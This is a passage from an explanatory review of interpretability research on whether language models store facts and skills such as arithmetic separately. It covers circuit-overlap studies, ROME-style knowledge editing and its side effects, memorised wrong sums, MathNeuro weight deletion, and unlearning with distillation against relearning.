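None of the four domains consists of factual recall. The language tasks include choosing a word's category, which probably requires a stored association. Some physical tasks are about which objects float or which materials dissolve, so a model could answer them partly from memorised facts. Logic and arithmetic share a domain, although deleting flat directions affected them very differently. A model could have separate neurons for each subject and still use the same mixture of lookup and procedure in all of them.

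### Arithmetic and grammar

Whether two tasks look separate also depends on how researchers compare their circuits. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared five tasks that test the form of language, such as grammar, with five that require broader abilities, including both reasoning and world knowledge. In five models, the circuits for the two groups shared few connections. But the circuits for the form tasks also shared few connections with each other, so there was no sign of a single language system.

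The result changed when Hanna and colleagues measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how well a model performs one task when only the circuit for another task is left working. Circuits for language tasks worked better on other language tasks than on the broader tasks. The two measures can give different results because a few shared connections may account for most of the performance.

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) used both measures to compare arithmetic with grammar. They tested five models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters on ten tasks, with 500 prompt pairs per task. To control for vocabulary, they wrote the same calculations in digits ("2 * 1 + 3") and in words ("two times one plus three"). They also included a task that required the model to write out an expression in words without calculating it.

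The table shows cross-task faithfulness for five of the tasks in Qwen3-8B, using the 2.5% of connections that mattered most for each. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the full model does when given the other prompt in the pair.

| Circuit taken from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Writing out a sum | Verb agreement | Naming a category |
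|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Writing out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The circuits for sums in digits and in words are almost interchangeable, and neither helps with making a verb agree with its subject ("the keys … are"). Kisako and colleagues conclude that models process arithmetic and grammar largely separately. The separation is weaker in the other direction. The circuit for verb agreement scores 0.24 on sums in digits, which is 40% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. The separation is clearer in Gemma-2-2B, where the verb agreement circuit scores only 0.02 on these sums and the arithmetic circuit scores 0.41.

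The circuit for writing out a sum scores 0.48 on calculating a sum, even though writing it out requires no calculation. Part of the reason is the fixed threshold of 2.5%, which gives an easy task more connections than it needs. Some of the extra connections may help with arithmetic. When the researchers used the smallest circuit that preserved 85% of each task's performance, this transfer weakened, and arithmetic and grammar separated more clearly.

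Naming a category, as in completing "roses, and other" with "flower", is the closest of these tasks to recalling a fact. Kisako and colleagues class it as linguistic, but in Qwen3-8B its circuit works better on sums (0.29) than on verb agreement (0.07), while in Llama-3.1-8B it works better on verb agreement. Neither result suggests that there is a stable group of memory circuits separate from the circuits for arithmetic.

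Kisako and colleagues also asked the models which part of an expression to calculate first, such as "2 * 5" in "6 + 2 * 5". If a model worked through expressions step by step, its arithmetic circuit should be good at this. In Qwen3-8B, the arithmetic circuit scored 0.36, hardly better than the verb-agreement circuit's 0.31. The researchers suggest that the models may handle several terms at once, possibly with a bag of heuristics.

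### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Sums written in digits and in words share most of their circuits, but that comparison doesn't show whether they share the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, using layers 16 onwards in Llama-3-8B.

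The three rankings overlapped most when the researchers kept only the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer, and the overlap fell as they added less important ones. Arithmetic in Llama-3-8B therefore seems to use a core set of neurons shared across formats, along with others that help in only one or two.

Two further experiments tested whether the model relies on this core. When Naganna and colleagues fixed all the other late-layer neurons at their averages, the model kept most of its performance on addition and subtraction. When they fixed only the shared neurons, performance dropped rapidly. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

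The models sometimes solved a problem in one format and failed in another. Out of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 96.9% right in Python, 75.4% in symbols and 65.3% as word problems. When the model had solved a problem as code or as a word problem but failed it in symbols, the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this with about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

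This is good evidence against a separate lookup table for each format. If a model had memorised "226 + 68 = 294" as a string, that entry wouldn't help it with a story about someone who has 226 apples and buys 68 more. A shared rule for results from 240 to 300 helps with the story, the equation, the code and thousands of other sums. Together, the neurons then behave like a skill, even though each part is only a heuristic.

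Reuse across formats doesn't by itself distinguish a skill from a fact. A model can give the capital of France in reply to a question, a quiz clue or an unfinished sentence, presumably by using the same stored association each time. When it does sums, however, a model reuses the same parts across different problems as well as different wordings.

The transplants are also less informative about calculation than the 97% suggests. The researchers copied activity at the last token, where a probe could read most answers from layer 19 onwards, so the copied activity probably contained much of the finished answer. The experiment shows that the model uses neurons with the same function in the final stage for all three formats, but the earlier steps could still differ. Naganna and colleagues interpret the failures as wrong activity in a shared circuit, which doesn't explain why the activity was wrong.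 The components that extract the numbers from the text could have caused the errors, and they might differ between formats.

Many of the shared neurons also seem to follow partly different rules in each format. When the researchers applied the labelling method of Nikankin and colleagues, 54% of the shared neurons for addition received exactly the same types of label in all three formats, compared with only 20% of those for multiplication. Broad rules are easy to match under that method, so some of the differences may come from the labels rather than the neurons.

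### Starting and continuing a memorised passage

If the boundary view is right, the most obvious place to look for dedicated memory machinery is the recitation of memorised text. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for it in GPT-Neo-125M. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about 16 million Wikipedia passages and found 4,047 cases in which it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They then shortened each of these prompts until the model stopped reciting the passage and wrote something different.

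At that point, the researchers looked for the connections that determine whether the model starts to recite and those that keep it reciting. They found a circuit of 141 connections for starting, 0.43% of the total, and one of 14 for continuing. Disrupting the larger circuit also stopped recitations that had already begun, cutting the share of correctly recited next tokens from 97% to under 13%, but the smaller circuit could not reliably start a recitation.

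The researchers suggest that a compact trigger determines when the model recites, while the text is stored more widely across the model. The trigger does not seem specific to Wikipedia, since disrupting the 141 connections also reduced correct recitation from 77.6% to 9.3% on computer code and from 90.5% to about 5% on general web text.

The evidence from these circuits is fragile, however. The circuits worked when Lasy and colleagues replaced activity with activity from carefully matched prompts, but not when the researchers set it to zero or to its average. Some of the passages are also formulaic. One introduces a Polish weightlifter and continues with "He", as many short biographies do. The model might produce that continuation from a general rule about biographies, without having memorised the passage.

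The experiment also included no arithmetic or factual questions, so it doesn't show whether disrupting the trigger would spare arithmetic and factual recall, or whether damaging the arithmetic circuits would spare recitation. The study locates one kind of memorised behaviour, but a double dissociation would require both of these results.

### Patients who lost one kind of arithmetic

Evidence from people fits the boundary view more closely. In 1997, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described two patients with brain damage who could still read and write numbers but had trouble calculating. One had lost rote verbal knowledge, including arithmetic tables, but still understood quantities. The other still knew arithmetic facts by rote but had trouble with quantities, especially when subtracting or finding the number halfway between two others.

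Both losses were within arithmetic, so a division between subjects can't explain them. Most other human evidence resembles the studies of language models more closely. Kisako and colleagues cite patients with severe aphasia who had lost much of their grammar but could still do arithmetic with nested operations, which separates mathematics from language. They also cite brain scans of professional mathematicians, in which the same network responded to mathematical statements whether the person retrieved the knowledge or worked it out, so the subject mattered more than the method.

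Psychologists disagree about whether even healthy adults answer sums such as 3 + 2 from memory. People take slightly longer to answer as the numbers get larger, even when both are small. Many psychologists think people recall the larger sums more slowly because they have practised them less. Others argue that adults still count, but so quickly and automatically that they don't notice. Either process could produce quick, accurate answers, in people or in language models.

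In a language model, an equivalent of the two patients would be damage that removes the answer to 7 × 8 but leaves 56 − 8 intact, and different damage that does the opposite. Researchers would have to match the problems for difficulty and frequency in the training text. Data from Llama3-8B make such a clean split look unlikely, since pairs of operators seem to share, on average, about 70% of their most important neurons.

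## Can one answer be changed without disturbing the skill around it?

Experiments show that small models can memorise a wrong answer to one sum and still add correctly, while edits to facts often alter other facts or leave the old answer stored in the model. Neither result would be expected if a model kept facts as separate entries and skills as shared procedures. An editor could then correct a capital city without side effects but couldn't change the answer to just one sum.

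### Rewriting a fact

Many current editing methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands (Seattle). They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer, and then restored the original activity in one place at a time. Across 1,000 facts, one important site was the middle MLP layers at the last token of the name. Restoring MLP activity there raised the probability of the right answer by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for attention.

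ROME treats one of these MLP layers as a memory and changes the matrix *W* that turns the activity of its neurons into the layer's output. The key, *k*ₑ, is the whole pattern of neuron activity at the last token of the subject. The value, *v*ₑ, is an output that would make the model give the new answer, for example "Paris", while changing its predictions after "The Space Needle is a" as little as possible. ROME then replaces *W* with

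*W*′ = *W* + (*v*ₑ − *Wk*ₑ)(*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)ᵀ / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)

where *C* records which patterns of activity are common in a sample of Wikipedia text. This is a rank-one change, because it adds a single output direction, in proportion to how well the input matches a single pattern. The new matrix returns exactly *v*ₑ for the key *k*ₑ. It follows from the formula that the output for any other key *k* moves in the same direction, by a fraction of the full change:

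fraction = (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ) / (*k*ₑᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ₑ)

The side effects therefore depend on how much of the pattern other inputs share. *C* protects common patterns. Suppose the edited key has one common component and one rare component, both with a strength of 1, and another input shares only the common one. Without *C*, that input would receive half the change. If *C* weights the common component 100 times as heavily as the rare one, the input receives only about 1%.

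Researchers judge edits by three standards, which the table applies to a fact and to a sum.

| Standard | Moving the Space Needle to Paris | Making 226 − 68 equal 159 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The model answers "Paris" | The model answers 159 |
| Generalisation | It also does so when the question is reworded | It also does so in word problems and code |
| Locality | Other Seattle landmarks stay in Seattle | 226 − 69, 228 − 70 and all other sums keep their answers |

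Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-J. The edited model preferred the new answer to the old one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when they reworded the prompt. For neighbouring subjects, it still preferred the right answer 78.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning did almost as well on the first two measures, but the fine-tuned model preferred the right answer for neighbouring subjects only 10.3% of the time.

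Even a successful edit works in only one direction, so changing how the model completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" takes a second edit. Meng and colleagues also did not investigate numerical or logical knowledge, so their results don't show whether the method could change the model's answer to a sum.

### Making 226 − 68 equal 159

Suppose that someone wants Llama3-8B to answer 159 instead of 158. One approach would be to change the heuristic neurons that produce the answer. The neuron for results from 150 to 180 is an obvious candidate, but it serves many other problems. With numbers up to 999, there are 1,000 − *r* subtractions with the result *r*. The result 150 therefore occurs 850 times (from 150 − 0 to 999 − 849), and the result 180 occurs 820 times. The 31 results in the range average 835 subtractions each, which gives

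31 × 835 = 25,885

or about 5% of all 500,500 problems, assuming that the neuron treats larger numbers in the same way as the numbers up to 300 that Nikankin and colleagues tested.

Changing this neuron wouldn't help much, because 159 lies in the same range as 158. The neurons for the last digit distinguish the two answers, and 49,700 of the subtractions have a result ending in 8. Changing one of those neurons would alter the scores in thousands of problems. It would change fewer answers, since each neuron contributes only a little and other rules support the right result.

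The alternative is to leave the rules alone and store an exception. A ROME-style edit could do this in principle, but its key would have to match only this subtraction. An edit keyed to 226 at its own position would affect all 227 subtractions that start with 226, and one keyed to 68 would affect all 932 that subtract 68. Information about the two numbers first comes together at the "=" sign, so the key would have to be the pattern of activity there.

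That pattern overlaps with the patterns for similar problems. To simplify, suppose that 226 − 68 activates four neurons equally, and ignore *C*. If 228 − 70, which has the same answer, activates three of the four, it receives three-quarters of the change. Suppose also that 158 leads 159 by 2 in both problems. An edit that adds 2.5 to the score of 159 on 226 − 68 changes that answer to 159, but it adds only about 1.9 on 228 − 70, where the answer stays 158. An edit that adds 4 on 226 − 68 changes both answers. An exception can therefore be local even when problems share neurons, provided that the edit isn't too large.

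*C* may offer little protection here. Subtractions are rare in Wikipedia, so a pattern that thousands of subtractions share could look rare and receive a large part of the change. An editor would probably need to estimate *C* from arithmetic prompts rather than from Wikipedia.

A changed sum also differs from a changed fact in what should follow from it. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. But if a model is edited to answer 226 − 68 with 159, drawing conclusions from the new answer would mean accepting that 67 equals 68, because 226 − 67 is already 159, so the only sensible aim is to make that one answer an isolated exception.

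### Models that memorise wrong sums

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied such exceptions. They trained a four-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 additions of two four-digit numbers, with a separate token for each digit. In 2,000 of the examples, every digit of the answer was wrong. For instance, an example might give 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485.

By step 4,000 of training, the model answered about 100% of the mislabelled problems correctly, although it had never seen their right answers. After step 5,000, it began to memorise the wrong answers. By the end, it reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and also got nearly all of 10,000 new sums right.

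The model still carried out the correct calculation for problems whose wrong answers it had memorised. Du and colleagues used the logit lens to see which first digit the model predicted at each layer. One layer before the end, it predicted the correct digit in about 50% of cases and the memorised wrong digit in about 10%. After the last layer, it predicted the correct digit in about 0% of cases and the memorised one in about 100%. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model completed the remaining digits almost perfectly.

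Du and colleagues then looked at how individual neurons stored the exceptions. The model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this error normally fires for sums from 2,000 to 4,000 and from 7,000 to 9,000, so it should have fired here. Its activity on this problem was 2.07 before the model memorised the error and 0.18 afterwards. Its overall pattern became noisier but remained recognisable. They call this an outlier heuristic, meaning an existing rule with an exception.

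To test the explanation, they took MLP activity from an early version of the model, saved before it had memorised the errors, and copied it into the finished model. Copying it into the higher layers greatly weakened the memorised answers but had little effect on ordinary sums.

The model seems to recall the exceptions from clues spread across the problem, rather than by matching the exact problem to a separate entry. When the researchers disabled attention heads that read the first digits of the two numbers, this badly impaired correct addition and weakened the memorised answers less. Disabling heads that read the second digits weakened the memorised answers by a similar amount but only mildly impaired correct addition.

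A second task gave similar results. Du and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on invented relationships and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", some paired with wrong answers. When they removed the mentor's identity from the model's activity, the memorised wrong answers became substantially less likely. A model that simply looked up the whole question wouldn't need the mentor's identity.

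These results are good evidence that a skill can contain exceptions, and that the exceptions can use the same neurons as the skill. They don't show that an exception can be added to a model after training. While the model memorised the 2,000 errors, training on 38,000 correct sums kept pushing it back towards ordinary addition. Editing the weights afterwards doesn't protect ordinary addition in this way unless the editing method includes its own safeguard.

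The test of locality was also fairly easy. At most about 1.5% of the 16 million possible problems in the range have both numbers within 5 of those in a mislabelled problem, so the model could get many of these close neighbours wrong and still score above 98% on randomly chosen sums. A stricter test would compare accuracy on close neighbours, such as 3536 + 4029, with accuracy on problems far from any exception.

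Most of the evidence comes from small models that perform only one task. The researchers also trained a model with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B from scratch on the addition task, and again found that correct answers appeared in earlier layers and memorised errors in later ones. They didn't test a model that had already learned arithmetic from ordinary text.

### Where an edit works and where a fact is stored

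If each fact has its own place in the model, facts should be easier to edit than sums. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* with 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. They used the noise-and-restore method of Meng and colleagues to estimate how much each layer contributed to recalling each fact, then edited the fact at different layers and compared the results.

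The estimates of how much each fact depends on a given layer were almost useless for predicting where an edit would succeed. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the estimates raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts that seemed to depend more on that layer.

The 94.7% probably exaggerates how much the choice of layer matters in general. ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so its success varied little among the others. But the main finding also held for other editing methods and other measures of success. Even when the researchers tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it, the estimates added at most about 3 percentage points to the variation explained.

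Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit at one layer can then override what the model has gathered at others, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer.

### Old facts that come back

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found that a model often still contains the old fact after an edit overrides it. They made thousands of edits with ROME and MEMIT, its successor for changing many facts at once. They then searched for a single set of weights in the edited layer that they could switch off to restore the original answers.

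For ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, switching off 10% of the layer's weights made the model prefer the original answer in 83% of the cases used to find those weights and 82% of new ones. Qwen2.5-7B required switching off 15.3% of the weights, which reversed 68% of the new edits. Switching off the same set of weights worked for facts that weren't used to find it, so this can't have supplied all the original answers, which must have remained elsewhere in the model.

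Holmov and colleagues argue that the edits work by sending an unusually strong signal, which later attention layers pick up instead of the original fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the answer was about 35 times its normal size. The edited model gave its new answers an average probability of 87%, compared with 4.5% for the true answers in the original model. Edits this strong are more likely to affect neighbouring inputs, as in the subtraction example where the editor added 4 instead of 2.5.

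The edited facts resemble the memorised wrong sums in that the model can retain the original answer, or the means of producing it, while a later stage overrides it. The two mechanisms may still differ in detail, since the wrong sums were learned over thousands of training steps and a ROME edit is a single calculated change.

A few words in the prompt can sometimes bring back the answer that an edit replaced. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited models and then placed text about the old answer before the question. For example, a model edited to name Donald Trump as US president might return to Joe Biden if the prompt began "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" In Llama3-8B-Instruct, edits by AlphaEdit, a newer method, succeeded 100% of the time on the plain question. When a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came before the question,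 the model gave the old answer in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit edits and 55.0% after ROME edits.

Xie and colleagues built their test set from cases in which they had already seen an edit fail this way, so these percentages don't apply to edits in general. They do show that an edit can score perfectly for efficacy and still depend on the wording around the question. The researchers traced the failures partly to attention heads in later layers, which brought information about the old answer to the end of the prompt.

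### Does the model understand the new fact?

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models respond to the meaning of a question or just associate a name with a new word. They applied nine editing methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one example, they edited the model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, then asked it to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

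The models often still answered "English". On one set of facts, Llama edited with MEMIT gave the new answer to 98.2% of ordinary questions and 69.4% of negated ones. When the researchers instead edited the model with negated statements, such as that the answer was *not* English, it gave the excluded answer to 81.5% of the ordinary questions.

Liu and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that editing methods rely on shortcuts and that all nine collapse on simple negation. On another set of facts, the same method gave the new answer to 77.5% of ordinary questions and only 6.2% of negated ones. Language models may also handle negated sentences badly without any editing. A separate test avoids this problem by having the model judge whether the edited statement is true or false. On the first set of facts, Qwen edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 93.4% of the time but judged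 the matching statement true only 37.3% of the time.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* that edited models can use new facts better than these tests suggest. They asked edited chat models questions that required both the new fact and a second, unedited one. Earlier tests mostly had the model complete a sentence with the final answer, but Ye and colleagues asked the questions in an ordinary chat and let the model reply at length.

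Another language model scored the replies for agreement with the new facts. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100 after ROME edits, compared with 6.4 before. Most replies got either full marks (56.7%) or none (24.2%). In 81.3% of the correct replies, the edited model worked through the two facts in order. Writing out the first answer makes the second step easier, as in the example of Dallas and Texas.

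The reply weakens the claim that edits produce only a reflex, but it doesn't show that the edits are local. The same edited Qwen model favoured the new answer over the correct one in 67% of other questions about the edited subject. For example, a model edited to change a person's birthplace might give the new city as the answer to an unrelated question about that person.

Part of the problem may be careless engineering. Ye and colleagues found that ROME and many later methods use a very high learning rate when searching for the new value, which produces abnormally large vectors. When they reduced the rate in MEMIT from 0.5 to 0.01, with no other improvement, it did better on all their measures than MEMIT-LTI, a method designed to stop edits from affecting other answers.

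### Shared weights or the kind of knowledge?

ROME's formula predicts that an edit will spread to inputs with similar keys, whatever kind of knowledge they involve. Since the key represents the subject, the edit should affect other questions about the same subject most. The results for Qwen3.5-9B fit this prediction. After the edit, the new answer wrongly won on 67% of other questions about the edited subject, but on only 18% of cases where the same question was asked about a different subject. For the unedited model, the figures were 6% and 14%.

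Two edits to the same subject can also interfere. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that two facts about one subject have almost identical keys in GPT-J. After the second edit, the first edit was much less likely to hold than when the two edits concerned different subjects. These are separate facts, but the model doesn't store them in a way that lets an editor change them independently.

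Shared subjects don't account for every side effect. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes effects on other facts about the same subject from effects on facts that seem unrelated but have similar representations inside the model. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes a more general measure of overlap:

similarity = cos(∇*P*(*a*₁ | *q*₁), ∇*P*(*a*₂ | *q*₂))

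Each gradient ∇*P* shows how the weights must change to make answer *a* to question *q* more likely. A similarity near 1 means the same small change would make both answers more likely, and a similarity near 0 means it would help one and barely affect the other. Overlap can be useful when both answers should change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) points out that overlap causes conflict when closely linked facts need to change in different directions, and that facts with many close neighbours are more vulnerable to accidental changes.

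The closest evidence for skills comes from *Reforming the Mechanism*, in which Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied patterns of logical inference in Qwen-2.5-3B, such as concluding from "A implies B" and "B implies C" that A implies C. They found the circuit for each pattern, fine-tuned the model on a few examples of one pattern, and measured how much its accuracy on the others changed. Patterns with more similar circuits affected each other more, on all three measures of similarity. Higher learning rates made edits generalise better within a pattern but also disturb other patterns more.

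Lei and colleagues call this the Circuit-Interference Law and say the interference is proportional to the overlap. Their evidence is a correlation, which is weaker than proportionality. Their measure also counts improvements as interference. But the result has the same direction as the results for facts.

Shared weights therefore seem to be a better guide to whether an edit will stay local than the distinction between facts and skills. That distinction is still often right, because the parts of a skill tend to serve many inputs. It fails for two facts about one person, which are hard to separate, and for small models that learned wrong answers to some sums but could still add.

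No published study seems to have compared the two predictors directly. Hase and colleagues examined only facts, Lei and colleagues examined only skills, and Du and colleagues trained exceptions into their models instead of editing them in afterwards. A direct test would edit facts and sums in the same model with the same method, and measure both the gradient similarity between each edited question and its neighbours and the damage to those neighbours. If the damage depends on shared weights, editing a fact and editing a sum should cause equal damage when their neighbours are equally similar. If editing sums still caused more, the distinction between facts and skills would help predict damage beyond what gradient similarity predicts.

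## Can a whole skill be removed and the facts left in place?

Deleting under 2% of a small model's weights can destroy its mathematical ability while harming its general knowledge little more than random damage would. But it is unclear which part of that ability depends on those weights, and models that lose an ability through unlearning often regain it after brief retraining. Developers get a cleaner separation when they plan for it from the start of training, but then they choose where to separate the skill from the rest of what the model learns.

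### Deleting the weights for mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, looked for weights that matter for mathematics but not for other text. Their method, MathNeuro, gives each weight the score

*S* = |*W*| × ‖*X*‖

where *W* is the weight and ‖*X*‖ is the overall strength of its input across a text. A weight of 0.5 with an input strength of 4 scores 2, while a weight of 2 with an input strength of 0.1 scores only 0.2. To get these scores, the researchers only had to run text through the model (forward passes), without calculating any gradients.

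They added up each weight's scores over 500 word problems from GSM8K, and did the same for 500 examples from RACE, a reading test, or MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. In each layer, they listed the highest-scoring weights for each kind of text. They then set to zero the weights that were only on the mathematics list.

In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this almost eliminated correct answers on GSM8K. When the researchers used MATH, a set of competition problems, instead, the effect was the same. Scores on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as when the researchers deleted the same number of random weights. When they deleted the whole mathematics list, including the weights it shared with the other list, the models lost their other abilities too.

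The deleted weights made up 1.5% of Llama 3.2 1B when the other list came from MMLU and 1.8% when it came from RACE. Whether a weight counts as specific to mathematics depends on the cutoff. For this model, each list contained the top 15% of weights, so a weight in the top 14% for mathematics but only the top 16% for reading would be deleted, although it matters almost equally to both. More than four-fifths of the top weights for mathematics were also on the other list.

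The result is also only a single dissociation, so GSM8K may simply be easier to disrupt than the two multiple-choice tests. A double dissociation would require isolating the weights for other abilities, which Christ and colleagues leave to future work.

### Calculation, number knowledge or problem-solving?

MathNeuro scores weights on whole word problems, so the weights it finds could help a model read numbers, calculate, or plan a solution. In the sheep problem, the edited model planned correctly and got only the final sum wrong. But in another example, Llama 3.2 1B solved a GSM8K problem before the deletion and could not write coherent working afterwards, so the deletion seems to affect more than calculation.

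Performance also collapsed on MathQA, a multiple-choice test that the researchers had not used to select the weights, so trouble with writing long solutions can't explain all of the damage. Scores mostly held up on tests of common sense, such as choosing which of two ways to do a household task would work. But those tests contain few numbers, so the deleted weights might partly serve to represent numbers in general.

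Christ and colleagues also strengthened the weights instead of deleting them. Multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model, raised GSM8K scores by 3 to 6 percentage points in four of the models. This confirms that the weights help solve word problems, but they could help at any stage.

Three tests that Christ and colleagues did not run would help separate the possibilities. Researchers could give the damaged model bare sums such as "226 − 68 =", ask it for numerical facts such as the year a war ended, and ask it to describe how to solve a problem without doing the calculations. If it failed only the sums, the weights would mainly serve calculation.

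### Removing multiplication and keeping addition

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on English text and on all four arithmetic operations, written both as equations and as word problems. They then tried to remove multiplication and division while preserving addition and subtraction.

The table shows results for two standard unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the unwanted problems and better on the others. Maximum entropy trains it to give every possible next token the same probability on the unwanted problems, while still training it normally on the others. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

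| Method | Learning rate (millionths) | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 87.5% | 86.75% |
| Gradient difference | 7 | 90.75% | 83.25% |
| | 8 | 81.5% | 1.5% |
| | 9 | 74% | 0% |
| Maximum entropy | 60 | 86% | 12.75% |
| | 90 | 79.5% | 1.25% |
| | 300 | 4.5% | 1.5% |

At the best settings, the model lost nearly all its ability to multiply and divide, while its addition and subtraction score fell by about eight points. The removal was fairly selective, but what was removed may not have been a skill in the strict sense. The multiplications used whole numbers from 1 to 20, which allow only 400 different problems, and the training set had 500,000 questions on multiplication and division. The model could therefore have memorised a times table and learned to find the right entry from a word problem.

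### Why the lost ability comes back

Lee and colleagues tested whether the ability was really gone by fine-tuning the model on multiplication and division again, for up to 500 steps. They tried ten learning rates and used whichever restored the ability most at each point. Models that had only gone through unlearning quickly regained it.

A more careful experiment rules out incomplete unlearning as the only explanation for this. The researchers trained another model, the oracle, from scratch without multiplication or division. They then trained two models to copy its outputs: the original model, which could multiply, and a new one with random weights. Both ended up behaving almost exactly like the oracle. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned all three on multiplication and division, the original model learned them much faster than the other two. Since the three had behaved almost identically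 before fine-tuning, the original model's weights must have retained something useful for these operations.

This suggested a remedy called distillation, in which a new model with random weights learns only from the outputs of the unlearned model. The new model has no remnants of the removed skill to build on. It still learns addition from those outputs, but they contain almost no information about how to multiply. After distillation from a maximum-entropy model, the new model relearned multiplication and division much more slowly.

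Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly. They replaced its weights θ with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβ*N*

where *N* is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new model. In their main comparison, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so each weight shrank to 40% of its value and received noise at 6% of the usual strength. This harms every ability, including the hidden remnants of multiplication. Training the damaged copy on the unlearned model's outputs then repairs only the abilities that those outputs still display.

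Higher values of α slowed relearning but made the repair take more compute. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80% of the compute. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

The method worked less well on an existing model, Gemma-2-2B, from which the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. The model relearned this knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by about 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the damaged copy too briefly, since their text amounted to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

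### What a bag of heuristics predicts

If arithmetic consists of many overlapping rules, removing any single part of a model should not destroy the skill. Consistent with this, Llama3-8B still solved most of the affected problems after Nikankin and colleagues silenced one type of rule. The weights MathNeuro identifies are also spread almost evenly across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, but this is weaker evidence of redundancy. The method takes the same percentage of weights from every layer before it filters them, which makes an even spread likely whatever the mechanism.

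Removing more rules should then weaken the skill gradually. In Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K scores fell as Christ and colleagues extended their lists to the top 5% of weights. After that the effect levelled off, and beyond the top 10% scores began to recover, because the longer lists overlapped more and so the filter left more weights in place.

In the table for gradient difference, accuracy on multiplication and division drops from 83.25% at one learning rate to 1.5% at the next. This drop may not be a counterexample, because accuracy can collapse even if support for the right answers declines smoothly. Suppose the right answer to every problem has a logit 2 higher than its closest rival. Reducing that lead by 1.9 changes no answers, but reducing it by 2.1 makes them all wrong. Researchers would need to measure the logits as well as the accuracy to distinguish a gradual loss from a sudden one.

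The heuristics account also predicts that damage should differ between operators without being confined to one. Removing multiplication should do some harm to addition, because the operators share many of their important neurons. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, addition did fall by about eight points, but this loss is hard to interpret because both unlearning methods kept training the model on addition and subtraction, which could have repaired much of the damage. The methods may also have taught the model to suppress its answers to multiplication problems without removing its ability to calculate them. The researchers reported multiplication and division together, so the results can't show whether losing one would harm the other.

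The fast relearning fits the last prediction, that surviving rules should help a model recover. But a suppressed algorithm would leave remnants too, so this isn't distinctive evidence for heuristics. A more informative test would be to take a model that has unlearned multiplication and fine-tune it only on products ending in 8. If it recovered those products and few others, it would be relearning separate rules. If all its multiplication returned at once, the fine-tuning would probably have removed a general block on a mechanism that was still intact.

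### Choosing a place for knowledge during training

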